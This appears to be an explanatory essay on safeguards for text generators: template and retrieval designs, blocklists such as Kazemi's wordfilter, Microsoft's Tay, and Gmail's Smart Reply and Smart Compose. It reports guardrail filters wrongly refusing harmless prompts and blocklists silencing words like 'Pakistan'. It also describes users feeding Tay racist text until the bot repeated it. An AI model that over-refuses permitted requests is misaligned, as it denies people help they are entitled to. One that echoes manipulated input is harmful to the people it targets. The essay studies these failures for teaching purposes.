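# Built-in and external safeguards for controlled text generation

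## Where a safeguard can sit in a text generator

A text generator is a program that produces sentences for people to read, such as a chatbot's replies or a summary of a medical guideline. Programmers have built such programs since the 1960s, using methods that differ widely in how much anyone can know about the output in advance. Some programs can only display sentences that a person has already read, while others compose new sentences that the user is often the first person to see.

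A designer can guard against harmful text either inside the generation process or outside it. A *built-in constraint* limits the process itself, making some outputs impossible or less likely, and usually reduces the range of text the system can produce. An *external control* separately checks the generator's input or output, and can block text, replace it or send it back for another attempt. Checking well often requires *contextual knowledge*, such as who is asking, what the conversation has been about, and what is true in the world.

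### Four ways to produce text

The simplest generator fills in a template. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, imitated a psychotherapist by searching the user's sentence for a known pattern and putting the matching words into a ready-made reply. It might answer "I am worried about my brother" with "Why are you worried about your brother?" Jurafsky and Martin (2026) recall in *Speech and Language Processing* that people held very personal conversations with it and even asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed. The programmer writes the template, but the words that fill it can come from the user, so the program may repeat an offensive word the user typed.

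Another kind of program stores complete replies and picks one. A similar kind copies a passage from a document and displays it word for word. One system can combine several methods. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes a chatbot with 22 response models, some of which filled templates while others retrieved stored replies or generated new text.

Free generation today uses a language model, which Jurafsky and Martin define as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", their example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and lower probabilities to other words. The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next word. In practice, the model predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A chatbot can answer questions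 this way because answers tend to follow questions in its training text.

Text generators are hard to make safe because they have too many possible outputs for anyone to read in advance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different strings of twenty tokens, and the model assigns nearly every one a probability above zero.

A language model's knowledge also stops when its training stops, so it cannot answer questions about a client's files or yesterday's news. The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Software splits a collection of documents into chunks and indexes them. When a question arrives, a retriever finds the chunks that match it best, and the language model composes an answer from the question and those chunks. Even if an editor has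 approved every document in the collection, the model writes a new answer rather than copying the approved text.

### From the training data to the finished reply

Developers can remove unwanted text from the training data or use *fine-tuning*, a further round of training on selected examples or on people's ratings of replies. Both methods shift the model's probabilities, but they are *soft constraints*, which make bad outputs less likely without ruling them out. People can also read and approve the source material, the stored replies or documents the system will work from, before anyone asks a question. During generation, software can impose a *hard constraint* by setting the probability of a forbidden token to zero. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, lists tools that restrict a model's output to a fixed pattern,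 a grammar or a menu of options.

The remaining places for a safeguard are the input and the output. An input filter screens the request before it reaches the model, and an output filter screens the reply before it reaches the user. Either filter can be a simple *blocklist*, which rejects text containing any word on a list, or a *safety classifier*, a second model that labels text as acceptable or not.

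*Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) reviews the methods available for large language models, from editing the training data to filtering the output. It finds that developers almost always combine several methods, and that even the most advanced methods cannot guarantee that a model will never produce undesirable text. This conclusion applies to models that compose freely. A program that can only pick from a list does offer a guarantee, though a narrower one than it may seem.

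### Two basic forms

Most of these designs are variations on two. In the first, people approve a set *A* of complete texts, and the program delivers the member of *A* that scores highest in the present context *c*:

*y\** = argmax *s*(*y*, *c*), over all *y* in *A*

*Building a Production Model for Retrieval-Based Chatbots* (Swanson, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes a help-desk system of this form. One neural network turns the conversation so far into a list of numbers, another does the same for each stored reply, and the score *s* is the dot product of the two lists (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The stored replies came from messages that human agents had sent. One version of the system stored the most frequent messages, while another grouped similar messages into clusters and stored the most common from each. The researchers thought that people could probably not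 review more than 10,000 replies, so the reviewers' reading time limits the size of *A*.

In the second form, the generator may propose any text *y*, and a check *g*(*y*, *c*) returns "accept" or "reject". After a rejection, the system shows a refusal or tries again.

The first form always outputs a text from *A*, which a person has read, so a bad scoring function *s* can only lead to a silly choice among approved texts. In the second form, all the protection comes from *g*, but the system can respond to requests that nobody foresaw.

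### A harmless sentence in the wrong place

Vetting a sentence removes harmful wording but does not ensure that the sentence will fit the context in which it is used. The reply "I think so" is harmless when someone asks whether the library opens on Sundays. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Safety of Conversational Models* that the same words become an endorsement when they answer a claim that everyone of a certain race is violent. A reviewer who saw "I think so" on a list of candidate replies would have no reason to remove it.

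An external check has the same problem if it receives only the response. Sun and colleagues collected about 11,000 pairs of a context and a response, choosing them so that every unsafe response looks safe by itself. They then tried existing detectors on a test portion and measured F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that are flagged. When Perspective API, a popular service for scoring toxic comments, received the response alone, its F1 on the unsafe responses was 11.5 out of 100, compared with 48.1 for labelling at random.

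The researchers also trained their own classifiers, which scored 84.0 overall with the context and 70.6 without it. Context raised the score from 63.0 to 85.2 for replies that offend the user, but only from 90.9 to 94.5 for unqualified medical advice, which is already recognizable from the names of medicines and the phrasing of advice. Because the collection was designed so that every unsafe case depends on context, these scores show how badly a check that ignores context can do, but they are weak evidence of how often it would fail in ordinary conversation.

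Some of the relevant context lies outside the conversation. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading chatbots and had a language model rate its safety, once for a generic user and once with a particular user's profile attached. Advice rated 5 out of 7 for the generic user was rated 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable people. A gap remained even when the questions included the personal facts that users said they would volunteer. The study is exploratory and did not validate the model's ratings against a large set of human ones, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

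A list-based system can also use some context. *Deploying a Retrieval based Response Model for Task Oriented Dialogues* (Poddar, Szarvas and colleagues, 2022) describes a customer-service bot at Amazon whose stored replies have conditions attached. If an order does not qualify for a refund, the program removes "I have issued a refund to your credit card" from the candidates before ranking them. Such a rule is exact, but someone has to think of it, and the data has to contain the fact it checks. The bot lacked detailed tracking information from the carriers, so its suggestions were worse for questions about returns already under way.

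### What each form costs

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 texts, of which 1% are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful texts but also blocks 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Delivered | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 5 harmful texts that get through are *false negatives*, and the 198 harmless texts that the filter blocks are *false positives*. About two thirds of the blocked texts are harmless, even though the filter wrongly blocks only 2% of harmless texts, because there are 99 times as many harmless texts as harmful ones. With *N* texts, a harmful share *p*, a catch rate *r* and a rate *f* of wrongful blocking, the filter passes *N*·*p*·(1 − *r*) harmful texts and blocks *N*·(1 − *p*)·*f* harmless ones. The harmless share of blocked texts rises as the generator improves.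 If only 0.1% of the texts are harmful, the same filter blocks about 200 harmless texts to stop nine or ten harmful ones.

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns the probability that a text is harmful, as an input filter in front of a small language model. The filter reduced the number of harmful benchmark prompts that the language model answered from 527 of 720 (73.2%) to 17 (2.4%), but it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 3 of 250 (1.2%) to 27 (10.8%). The harmless prompts came from a benchmark for needless refusals, with questions like "What is suicide?", so everyday requests would probably be refused less often. A prompt counted as answered if the model did not refuse it, even if the answer was safe. A co-author read 40 of the answers to harmful prompts given without the filter and found that six were safe.

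Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a more lenient arrangement that blocked only the most suspicious prompts outright. For doubtful prompts, the model replied and Jev scored the reply without being given the prompt. Wrongful refusals fell to 4.0%, but answers to harmful prompts rose to 5.6%. The reply check stopped 13 replies, six of which were harmless according to human review.

A hypothetical set of approved replies blocks nothing and lets out no unvetted wording, but it has no suitable reply for 30% of requests. That leaves 3,000 of 10,000 requests without a proper answer, whereas the hypothetical filter loses 198 harmless texts. Which safeguard is better depends on what the five texts that escape the filter would do, since five wrong drug doses in 10,000 would be intolerable but five tasteless jokes might be acceptable.

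A system's *coverage* is the share of real requests for which it has a suitable answer, and a gap of 30% is not a harsh assumption. Swanson and colleagues counted how often the message a human agent had actually sent was on the list. A list of the 1,000 most frequent messages contained it 33% of the time and a list of the 10,000 most frequent 45%, so ten times as much reading added twelve points. Exact matching understates coverage, because a different reply may work just as well. Poddar and colleagues used a more practical measure and found that human agents, using only the initial pool of stored replies, could settle 52% of contacts about starting a return and 39% of those about a return or refund in progress.

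Poor coverage can also lead to an irrelevant reply instead of no reply. The help-desk program always had a highest-scoring reply to offer, but in a blind test on 322 conversations, annotators judged about a fifth of its choices irrelevant. The researchers give "Goodbye!" in response to a broken phone as an example of an irrelevant reply. The annotators also judged 16% of the human agents' messages irrelevant, so the program was not far behind.

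### Four different promises

A designer who calls a system safe may be promising any of several things. Suppose a painkiller leaflet says, "Adults may take two tablets every six hours. People with liver disease should not take this medicine." A user asks how many tablets he may take, and a chatbot displays only the first sentence. The reply is acceptably worded, exactly faithful to its source, and relevant, but it is incomplete because it omits the warning that a user with liver disease needs.

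Approving a set of replies in advance ensures acceptable wording, and a good classifier does so most of the time, but neither ensures fidelity to a source. Software that copies passages can provide a strict form of fidelity called a *verbatim guarantee*, which means that any text marked as a quotation appears word for word in the source. RAG alone does not provide this guarantee because the model rephrases the passages it receives. Relevance depends on the scoring function or the retriever, even when editors have approved the replies.

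Completeness is probably the hardest of the four to ensure, because the check has to compare the reply with everything in the source that bears on the person asking. It can also be lost very early, when documents are split into chunks. Tang and colleagues note that the simplest method, a fixed-length window, cuts documents off mid-thought. If the cut falls between the leaflet's two sentences, the warning may never reach the model, and an output filter that receives only the finished reply will let the incomplete reply through.

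## Twitter bots: chosen word lists and blocklists

In the 2010s, hobbyists wrote small programs called bots that posted jokes, poems and random sentences to Twitter, usually without anyone reading the posts first. Many bots filled in templates. Metaphor-a-Minute, which the internet artist Darius Kazemi built in May 2012, used the pattern "a [noun] is a [noun]: [adjective] and [adjective]". During the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, the bot posted only about the police, and the blogger Molly White gives "a cop is a tyrant: uncontrolled and terrible" as an example.

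Kazemi's rule was that his bots should not post anything he would not say himself. Botmakers could follow such a rule by choosing the material that went into the program, a built-in constraint, or by checking each finished post against a blocklist, an external control.

### Choosing the words and texts

If a programmer gives a template 200 nouns and 200 adjectives, no other word can fill its slots. Bots that post passages from a text are similarly limited to what the text contains. In a discussion published by the online magazine Autostraddle in April 2016, Kazemi called the two extremes "closed" and "open". A closed bot has a fixed number of possible posts. His example was Allison Parrish's @everyword, which tweeted the words of the English language one at a time over seven years. An open bot draws on outside material, such as the day's headlines, so its maker cannot read everything in advance.

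Botmakers sometimes abandoned a project because of its source material. Parker Higgins wanted to make a bot from popular sheet music of the early 1900s, digitised by the New York Public Library, but gave up when he found that much of it was extremely racist. The journalist Sarah Jeong reported this in "How to Make a Bot That Isn't Racist" (Motherboard, March 2016), and Higgins (2016) reproduces the passage in *Making ethical bots, over at Motherboard*. He told Jeong that the songs had been acceptable in their day but were not what he wanted his bot to say, and that he was responsible for the bot even though it did not speak for him. He could perhaps have used only the harmless songs, but someone would have had to read them all to find those.

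How much a bot alters its source also matters. *Ethical bot-making*, an undated set of guidelines by another botmaker, suggests that it is probably acceptable for a bot reciting *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* to quote the novel's racial slurs. A bot that builds random sentences from the novel's vocabulary would be harder to defend, because its sentences lack the narrator and story that help readers of the recital understand how the slurs are meant.

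According to the same guidelines, botmakers often use material they have not fully vetted. Metaphor-a-Minute took random words from Wordnik, an online dictionary, and Kazemi assumed that Wordnik had already removed the worst ones. After three or four days, the bot posted a metaphor about a homophobic slur (Kazemi, 2012, *The strange journey of Metaphor-a-Minute*). Kazemi kept using Wordnik but made a list of words to exclude.

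### How wordfilter works

Kazemi started with someone else's list of 458 "bad words". It seemed designed for a children's chat room and included words he was happy for the bot to use, such as "hacker" and "porn". He cut the list to about 30 words and added about 15 of his own, nearly all of them terms that denigrate a particular group of people. He blocked some words even though they also have innocent meanings. "Bitch" can mean a female dog, but the bot might produce "a woman is a bitch", and he did not want to argue that the sentence was about dogs.

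In September 2013 he released his list as a free software package called wordfilter, which Kazemi (2013), in *New npm package for bot-makers*, introduces with the warning that no filter can be perfect. A bot passes its finished text to the package, which returns "true" if any listed string occurs anywhere in the text. The bot can then throw the text away and compose another. Capital letters make no difference, according to the documentation that Kazemi published as dariusk, in *wordfilter*. If *B* is the list and *y* is the text, both in lower case, the rule is:

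reject *y* if at least one string *b* in *B* is a substring of *y*

A substring is any unbroken run of characters, so it can be part of a longer word. "Homogenous" contains "homo", and "Pakistan" contains "paki", a slur against South Asians. A program could avoid both errors by matching only whole words, but it would then miss new insults that someone had made by joining a listed word to another. With "homo" and "paki" on the list, the two methods give these results:

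| Text contains | Whole-word matching | Substring matching |
|---|---|---|
| A listed slur standing alone | Rejected | Rejected |
| A new compound built on a listed slur | Passed | Rejected |
| "homogenous" | Passed | Rejected |
| "Pakistan" | Passed | Rejected |

Kazemi chose substring matching because people invent compound slurs faster than he could list them, and he accepted that it would also block "homogenous" and "Pakistan". This mattered little for a bot like his, because readers weren't expecting any particular metaphor and wouldn't notice if the program discarded one and drew another. Whole-word matching also makes mistakes. Coding Horror's *Obscenity Filters* gives the example of "great tits", the name of a kind of bird.

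Filtering words by spelling can work better than filtering them by meaning. The bot @blessthisdoobie paired a noun with a rhyming verb, using a database that labeled ethnic slurs. Its maker, Hatkirby, had excluded every noun with that label, but the bot still posted the n-word. Hatkirby explains in *RE: @blessthisdoobie tweeted a slur* that the database also contained an obscure verb with the same spelling and an innocent meaning. Hatkirby then changed the program to exclude any noun or verb spelled like a slur, because readers see only the spelling.

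A blocklist also needs upkeep. Kazemi was still adding words when he released wordfilter, but *wordfilter vulnerabilities*, a page from the software security company Snyk, now rates the package as inactive and dates its last release to ten years ago. Botmakers can add words themselves, but the original list won't block newer slurs unless they contain one already on the list.

### Why Tay shocked the botmakers

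On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young woman on Twitter. *How to fix Microsoft's offensive chatbot using tips from Marvin Minsky* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes how Tay reused text from its conversations in its replies and tweets. Users fed it racist and anti-Semitic statements, and in less than a day it was posting such statements itself. Microsoft took it offline and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

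The botmakers Jeong interviewed thought that Microsoft had neglected precautions they took for granted. One, known as thricedotted, objected to feeding an algorithm data that nobody had vetted "even a little bit". Kazemi said that Microsoft should have generated a million posts in advance, skimmed as many as possible and redesigned the program to remove what looked bad. Rosenberg (2016) quotes both in *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* Higgins considered slurs the easy part, and Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* repeats his remark that preventing them takes "one more line" of code.

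Rob Dubbin, who made the bot Olivia Taters, knew that a filter alone was not enough. In passages of Jeong's article that Boing Boing (2016) reprinted, he says that Olivia would still post offensive tweets that his filter missed, so he kept adjusting the program and deleting tweets by hand. Olivia replied only to people who followed it and had therefore agreed to hear from a bot. The number of tweets Tay posted astonished him, because nobody could supervise a bot this way if it tweeted thousands of times an hour.

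Tay's safeguards are less clear. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had apparently not filtered specific terms such as racist labels. However, the chatbot researcher Caroline Sinders noticed that Tay had prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. In *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, Sinders (2016) found no prepared answers for "rape" or "domestic violence". Microsoft evidently foresaw that some subjects were dangerous, but its coverage of them was patchy.

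A blocklist would probably have stopped Tay's slurs, but not the pictures of Hitler on which it wrote "swag", because a program checking the text would have found only that word. MIT Technology Review considered a list of forbidden terms, a limit on learning from any single user, and a human moderator, and concluded that none of these would address Tay's lack of understanding.

### What a blocklist silences

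Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018), in *Let's Talk About Race*, criticize blocklists for removing more than slurs. They cite Kazemi's remark about "Pakistan" and reply that a chatbot that cannot mention an entire country makes that country and its diaspora invisible. They also quote the novelist Gloria Naylor, whose relatives gave their own meanings to a slur that white people used to degrade them. A list of strings cannot distinguish their use of the word from a racist's. Deleting the word also does not remove the racism, which people can express in other words.

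Schlesinger and colleagues want chatbots that can discuss race well, and they propose training them on conversations collected for that purpose. This would require far more work than a blocklist, and the chatbots could still produce slurs.

Their objection is strongest for programs that hold conversations. They note that some chatbots also check the user's words and, after a match, warn the user to change direction. A chatbot using Kazemi's list would give this warning to someone who wrote "My family comes from Pakistan". Metaphor-a-Minute did not converse with users, but the list would still prevent it from posting metaphors about Pakistan.

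*Ethical bot-making* calls word filters crude and says they miss a lot, but recommends them because people forgive a bot that accidentally implies something unpleasant more readily than one that repeats a slur. *Poem Bot*, an account of a bot that tweets old poems, makes a similar case. Its maker doubted that the borrowed list contained every common slur but thought it would still stop many damaging poems, and argued that followers had not signed up to see dead poets insult their communities. Neither botmaker was answering Schlesinger and colleagues, and the two positions are compatible, since a filter can prevent the worst posts and also stop a bot from discussing a country.

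A programmer could avoid some of the overblocking by adding "Pakistan" to a list of exceptions or having the software hold doubtful posts for a person to read. *badwords*, another word-list package, comes with a warning that outright blocking can cause problems and a suggestion to use such lists for flagging. Reclaimed slurs are harder to handle because they are spelled the same as when they are used as insults. Replacing the list with a classifier does not automatically solve this, as the title of *Harmful speech detection by language models exhibits gender-queer dialect bias* indicates.

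### Approved words in an offensive sentence

Suppose a botmaker uses the template "A [noun] is a [noun]" and approves three words for each slot:

| First slot | Second slot |
|---|---|
| lighthouse | ladder |
| violin | promise |
| refugee | parasite |

The program can now produce nine sentences. "A refugee is a promise" is touching and "A violin is a parasite" is odd, but "A refugee is a parasite" is a dehumanising insult. The botmaker approved every word in it, and Wordfilter wouldn't block it because neither noun is a slur. Adding "parasite" to the blocklist would also remove two harmless sentences, and adding "refugee" would stop the bot from mentioning refugees at all.

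With nine sentences, the botmaker can read them all. Metaphor-a-Minute's longer template has two nouns and two adjectives. Lists of 1,000 nouns and 1,000 adjectives would therefore give 1,000⁴, or a trillion, possible posts, but vetting the lists means reading 2,000 words. Kazemi's suggested test of a million posts would cover at most one millionth of the combinations, although it would include about 63% of the million noun pairs at least once. Reading the test posts at one per second, day and night, would take more than eleven days.

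Kazemi met this problem in another of his bots, Two Headlines, which took the subject of one news headline and put it into another. The bot sometimes produced jokes such as "Bruce Willis looks stunning in her red carpet dress", which mock transgender people by treating a man in a dress as ridiculous. Kazemi had expected little trouble because professional news sites do not print slurs in their headlines, but two harmless headlines could combine into such a joke. In *Transphobic joke detection* (2015), he estimated that this happened in about one joke out of 200.

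Kazemi wrote a check for that combination. The program looks up whether the first word of the old subject and the first word of the new one are each probably a man's or a woman's name. If one is male and the other female, it discards the joke. The check once blocked a swap of "Star Wars" with "Sean Combs" because Star is a woman's name. He was willing to lose ten possibly good jokes to stop one bad one. At one bad joke in 200, that would mean discarding 11 of every 200 jokes, or 5.5%.

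This worked because Kazemi knew exactly how his bot produced the offensive joke. He did not claim to have a general solution, and the check would miss a subject like "Actor Bruce Willis", whose first word is not a name. Allison Parrish gave the broader reason in the Autostraddle discussion, saying that the harm in language depends on intention and circumstances, while a program has little to work with except the words themselves.

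### Replacing the template with a language model

If a botmaker replaces the template with a language model, wordfilter works the same way, because it needs only the finished text. It still guarantees only that posts passing the filter contain no listed string.

The hand-picked nouns and adjectives no longer limit the output, because the model can produce almost any word. The botmaker could put the approved words in the model's instructions, but this would be only a soft constraint. Software could restore the hard constraint by allowing only the approved words, but the model would lose most of its range and could still combine those words into sentences such as "A refugee is a parasite."

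A blocklist can also miss more in longer texts, since a model can write a whole paragraph arguing that refugees are parasites without using a single listed string. The filter is also more likely to reject a harmless text if it is long. Suppose that one word in 2,000 is innocent but contains a listed string, and that such words occur independently. The filter would then wrongly reject about 0.4% of eight-word metaphors but 14% of 300-word answers. A metaphor bot can try again with different words, but if a user asks a chatbot for a short history of Pakistan, wordfilter will reject every answer that names the country.

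## Gmail: a fixed set of replies, then free composition

Google has used both basic designs in one product. In November 2015 it launched Smart Reply, which offered short, ready-made answers to an incoming email. In May 2018 it announced Smart Compose, which uses a language model to finish the sentence a person is typing. Since 2024 Google has been adding replies that its large language model, Gemini, composes.

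In all three, a person decides whether to send the text. A bad suggestion therefore does less damage than a bad tweet from an unsupervised bot, as long as the person reads it before sending it.

### How Smart Reply chose three answers

Smart Reply first appeared in Inbox, a separate app for reading Gmail. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) found in *Smart Reply* that about a quarter of email replies had 20 tokens or fewer, and they set out to save people from typing these on a phone. By 2016 the system was helping with 10% of all replies sent from Inbox on mobile devices.

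Each incoming email went first to a *triggering model*, a small neural network that estimated how likely the recipient was to answer from a phone. It used the words of the email and facts such as whether the sender was in the recipient's address book. If the estimate was too low, the user saw no suggestions. About 11% of messages passed this check.

The triggering model was supposed to withhold suggested replies to advertisements, open-ended questions and messages on sensitive topics, but its training data recorded only whether people had replied, with no messages marked as sensitive. The model would therefore withhold suggestions after news of a death, for instance, only if people seldom answered such news from their phones.

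For messages that passed, the system picked replies from a *response set*, a fixed list of complete replies that Kannan and colleagues call *R*. They built it in advance, starting with a few million of the most frequent anonymised sentences in users' email. Software reduced variants such as "Thanks for your kind update" and "Thanks for the status update" to a common form. The researchers then defined 100 clusters by hand, each for one intent, such as thanking or agreeing, and gave each three to five example replies.

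A program spread these labels to other sentences that shared words and short phrases with the examples. It also tried starting new clusters from unlabelled sentences, which produced up to five times as many clusters as the researchers had defined. Finally, human raters checked whether the highest-scoring sentences in each cluster belonged there.

The raters judged whether a reply belonged in its cluster, not whether it was suitable to suggest. A rude refusal could correctly belong in a cluster of refusals. Kannan and colleagues describe no separate check for rudeness, so the quality of *R* seems to have depended largely on which clusters and frequent sentences they included.

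The underlying model could have written its own replies, but Kannan and colleagues restricted it to *R* because common replies in real email are often unfit to suggest. Their examples include "your the best!" (misspelled), "thanks hon!" (too familiar) and "Leave me alone". They considered limiting the model's vocabulary instead, but thought this would catch only simple cases such as profanity and spelling errors, because people can phrase an offensive statement in many ways. All three words of "Leave me alone" are harmless, so a blocklist like the botmakers' would allow it. With a list of whole replies, an editor can delete that one and still allow its words in others.

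The system looked for the reply *r* in *R* with the highest *P*(*r* | *o*), its probability given the original message *o*. This is the product of the probabilities of the reply's words, each given the message and the reply's earlier words:

*P*(*r* | *o*) = *P*(*r*₁ | *o*) × *P*(*r*₂ | *o*, *r*₁) × … × *P*(*r*ₘ | *o*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₘ₋₁)

A neural network called an LSTM, which processes text one word at a time, supplied these numbers.

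The highest-scoring replies often meant the same thing. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", nearly all of the top ten were versions of "Yes, I'll be there". A diversity rule therefore skipped any reply from the same cluster as a higher-scoring suggestion. If the top two then included a clear yes and none of the top three was a no, the program searched again among negative replies and put the best one in third place. In the meeting example, the user saw "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow."

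Switching the diversity rule off reduced clicks by about 7.5%. The system also had no information about whether the user was free, so the rule helped by offering both answers and letting the user choose.

### Searching a prefix tree

Smart Reply processed hundreds of millions of messages a day, too many to score every reply in *R* each time. Kannan and colleagues stored *R* as a *prefix tree*, or trie, in which replies that start with the same words share a branch. Here is a made-up set of five replies to "Can you come to lunch on Friday?":

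```
start
 ├── Yes ──── I ──┬── can
 │                └── will
 ├── Sure ─── thing
 └── Sorry ─┬── I ──── can't
            └── not ── Friday
```

Suppose the model gives the first word "Yes" a probability of 0.4, "Sure" 0.3 and "Sorry" 0.1. The remaining 0.2 goes to words that start no reply in the set. With similar made-up numbers for the later words, the replies score as follows:

| Reply | Probability |
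|---|---|
| Sure thing | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Yes I can | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Yes I will | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| Sorry I can't | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04 |
| Sorry not Friday | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 |

To save time, the program calculates only some of these products. It uses *beam search*, which keeps the *b* most probable beginnings after each word and drops the others. With *b* = 1, it keeps only "Yes" after the first word and finishes with "Yes I can", so it misses the most probable reply. With *b* = 2, it keeps "Yes" and "Sure". After the second word, "Yes I" has a probability of 0.20 and the finished reply "Sure thing" has 0.18. Adding a third word to "Yes I" lowers its probability to 0.12 at most, so the program chooses "Sure thing". The search drops both refusals after the first word, so the diversity rule requires a separate search for negative replies.

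If the model also gives "hon" a probability of 0.3 after "Yes", the program ignores it because the tree has no branch from "Yes" to "hon". This is a hard constraint inside the generation process, so every search ends with a complete reply from *R*. Software can similarly enforce word-for-word quotation by blocking each token that would depart from the source.

Scoring every reply takes up to |*R*| × *l* steps of the network, where |*R*| is the number of replies and *l* is the length of the longest, while beam search takes about *b* × *l*, where *b* is the beam size. For 10,000 replies of up to ten words, exhaustive scoring takes up to 100,000 steps, and a beam of 16 takes about 160. Kannan and colleagues found that a beam of 16 gave the same best reply as exhaustive scoring for 93% of messages, and a beam of 128 did so for 99%. For the remaining messages, the user may get a slightly less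 fitting reply, but it is still one from *R*.

### "I love you"

*R* could not prevent the system from offering an approved reply to the wrong message. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) says that an early prototype tended to suggest "I love you" in response to almost anything. The engineers had trained the model to produce likely replies, and "I love you" is very common in email, so it scored well whenever the model was uncertain. Google's launch announcement for the product, also titled *Computer, respond to this email*, says it was a common suggestion when staff tried the system at work. Business Insider's *Google had to change Gmail's new Smart Reply responses* (2018) mentions another early favourite, "Sent from my iPhone". Phones add that line automatically, so its frequency is little evidence of what people choose to write.

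Like "I think so", the sentence looks harmless on a list, and Kannan and colleagues name it among the clusters they defined by hand.

Google solved this by adjusting each reply's score for how common the reply is in general. Suppose "I love you" has a probability of 0.02 both after a message about scheduling and across all messages, while "I can do Tuesday" has a probability of 0.01 after this message but 0.0001 across all messages. "I love you" ranks higher on raw probability, but dividing the first number by the second gives it a score of 1 and "I can do Tuesday" a score of 100. Kannan and colleagues used a lighter correction than full division, but it still pushed the generic "Yes!" out of the top ten for the meeting invitation.

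The correction makes unsuitable replies rarer but doesn't rule them out. If someone writes "Dad is back in hospital", *R* still allows "Sounds good!" as an answer. Only the triggering model, the score or the user's own judgement can prevent that reply from being sent.

The fixed list also limited coverage. In a sample of 10 million short replies, more than 40% occurred only once, so a list of frequent sentences would miss them. The list still had to be long. On an average day, Smart Reply made about 12,900 different suggestions from 376 clusters, and users chose nearly a third of those suggestions at least once.

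In 2017 Google replaced the LSTM with a system that scored replies by dot product, much as the help-desk chatbot did. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou et al., 2017) reports that users clicked on the new system's suggestions 4% more often, and that the system found them in 1% of the time the LSTM took. Google kept the triggering model and the diversity rule, and every suggestion was still guaranteed to come from the fixed list *R*.

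The old system penalised common replies, but the new training method made the model favour long, specific ones, so Henderson and colleagues had to give common replies a bonus instead. Without the bonus, the suggestions for "Did you manage to print the document?" were "It's printed", "I have printed it" and "Yes, all done". All three mean that the document had been printed, which the software had no way to check. With the bonus, one of the three suggestions was "No, I didn't."

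### Smart Compose writes its own words

Smart Compose makes suggestions while the user types, which a list of complete replies could not do well. If someone has received "Thursday is great!" and types "I will work on T", it suggests "hursday". In *Gmail Smart Compose*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) considered Smart Reply's "human-curated whitelist" less flexible and less sensitive to context.

Smart Compose's language model was trained on about 8 billion English messages and has a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words. It predicts the next words from what the user has typed, the subject line, the email being answered, the date and time, and the user's region. Like Smart Reply, it uses beam search, but without a tree of approved replies, so it can suggest almost any sequence of words in its vocabulary unless another rule blocks it.

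One such rule is a confidence threshold. The program adjusts each suggestion's log-probability for its length and shows the best suggestion only if its adjusted score passes the threshold. Google set the threshold to control how often suggestions appeared, not to limit the rate of harmful ones. Across four versions of the model, one-word suggestions matched what the user went on to write about 85% of the time, and five-word suggestions matched 32% to 44% of the time. Short completions are therefore safer to offer, although a suggestion that doesn't match can still be acceptable.

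The program can also drop offensive words during the search. This strictly excludes those words but, like the botmakers' lists, does not constrain what the permitted words mean in combination.

Smart Compose needed a new privacy safeguard because a language model can memorise a rare passage from its training data and later offer it to a stranger. As with Smart Reply, the researchers could not read the emails, and software replaced infrequent words, personal names and phone numbers in the training data with placeholders. Smart Reply also allowed a sentence into *R* only if it was frequent across many users, which kept one person's private sentence off the list. For Smart Compose, Wu (2018) explains in *Smart Compose* that Google tested whether the model had memorised anything other than common phrases that several people used. Even a thorough test of this kind looks for leaks rather than preventing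 them, and neither Wu nor Chen and colleagues report the results in numbers.

Google later added a small second model for each user, trained on that user's own sent mail. The system mixes the two:

*P*(final) = *α* × *P*(personal) + (1 − *α*) × *P*(global)

An *α* of about 0.4 worked best in tests. The global model alone completed "Will this work for sm" with "all group", while the mixture completed it with "artcompose" for a test user who evidently wrote about Smart Compose. Keeping the personal models separate lets the system suggest a user's unusual phrases to that user without the shared model learning them.

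### Why Google blocked "him" and "her"

In January 2018 a Google research scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and Smart Compose suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Chen and colleagues found that "nurse" similarly led it to suggest "her". The team of about 15 tried several workarounds, judged that none was both unbiased and worth the trouble, and then blocked Smart Compose from suggesting any gendered pronoun. Product leaders explained the decision to Reuters in November 2018, and Global News published the report as *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*. Google told Mashable that the block had been in place since the launch in May.

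The confidence threshold could not have caught this error, because the model gave "him" a high probability. A model with perfectly accurate statistics would have the same problem. If 80% of investors were men, "him" would be the best guess and would still be wrong for one investor in five. To choose correctly, the program would need information about this particular investor, which the email often does not contain.

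Blocking gendered pronouns affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have suggested something, according to Gmail's product manager Paul Lambert. It also removed some pronouns that would have been right, such as "him" after the user has mentioned a brother.

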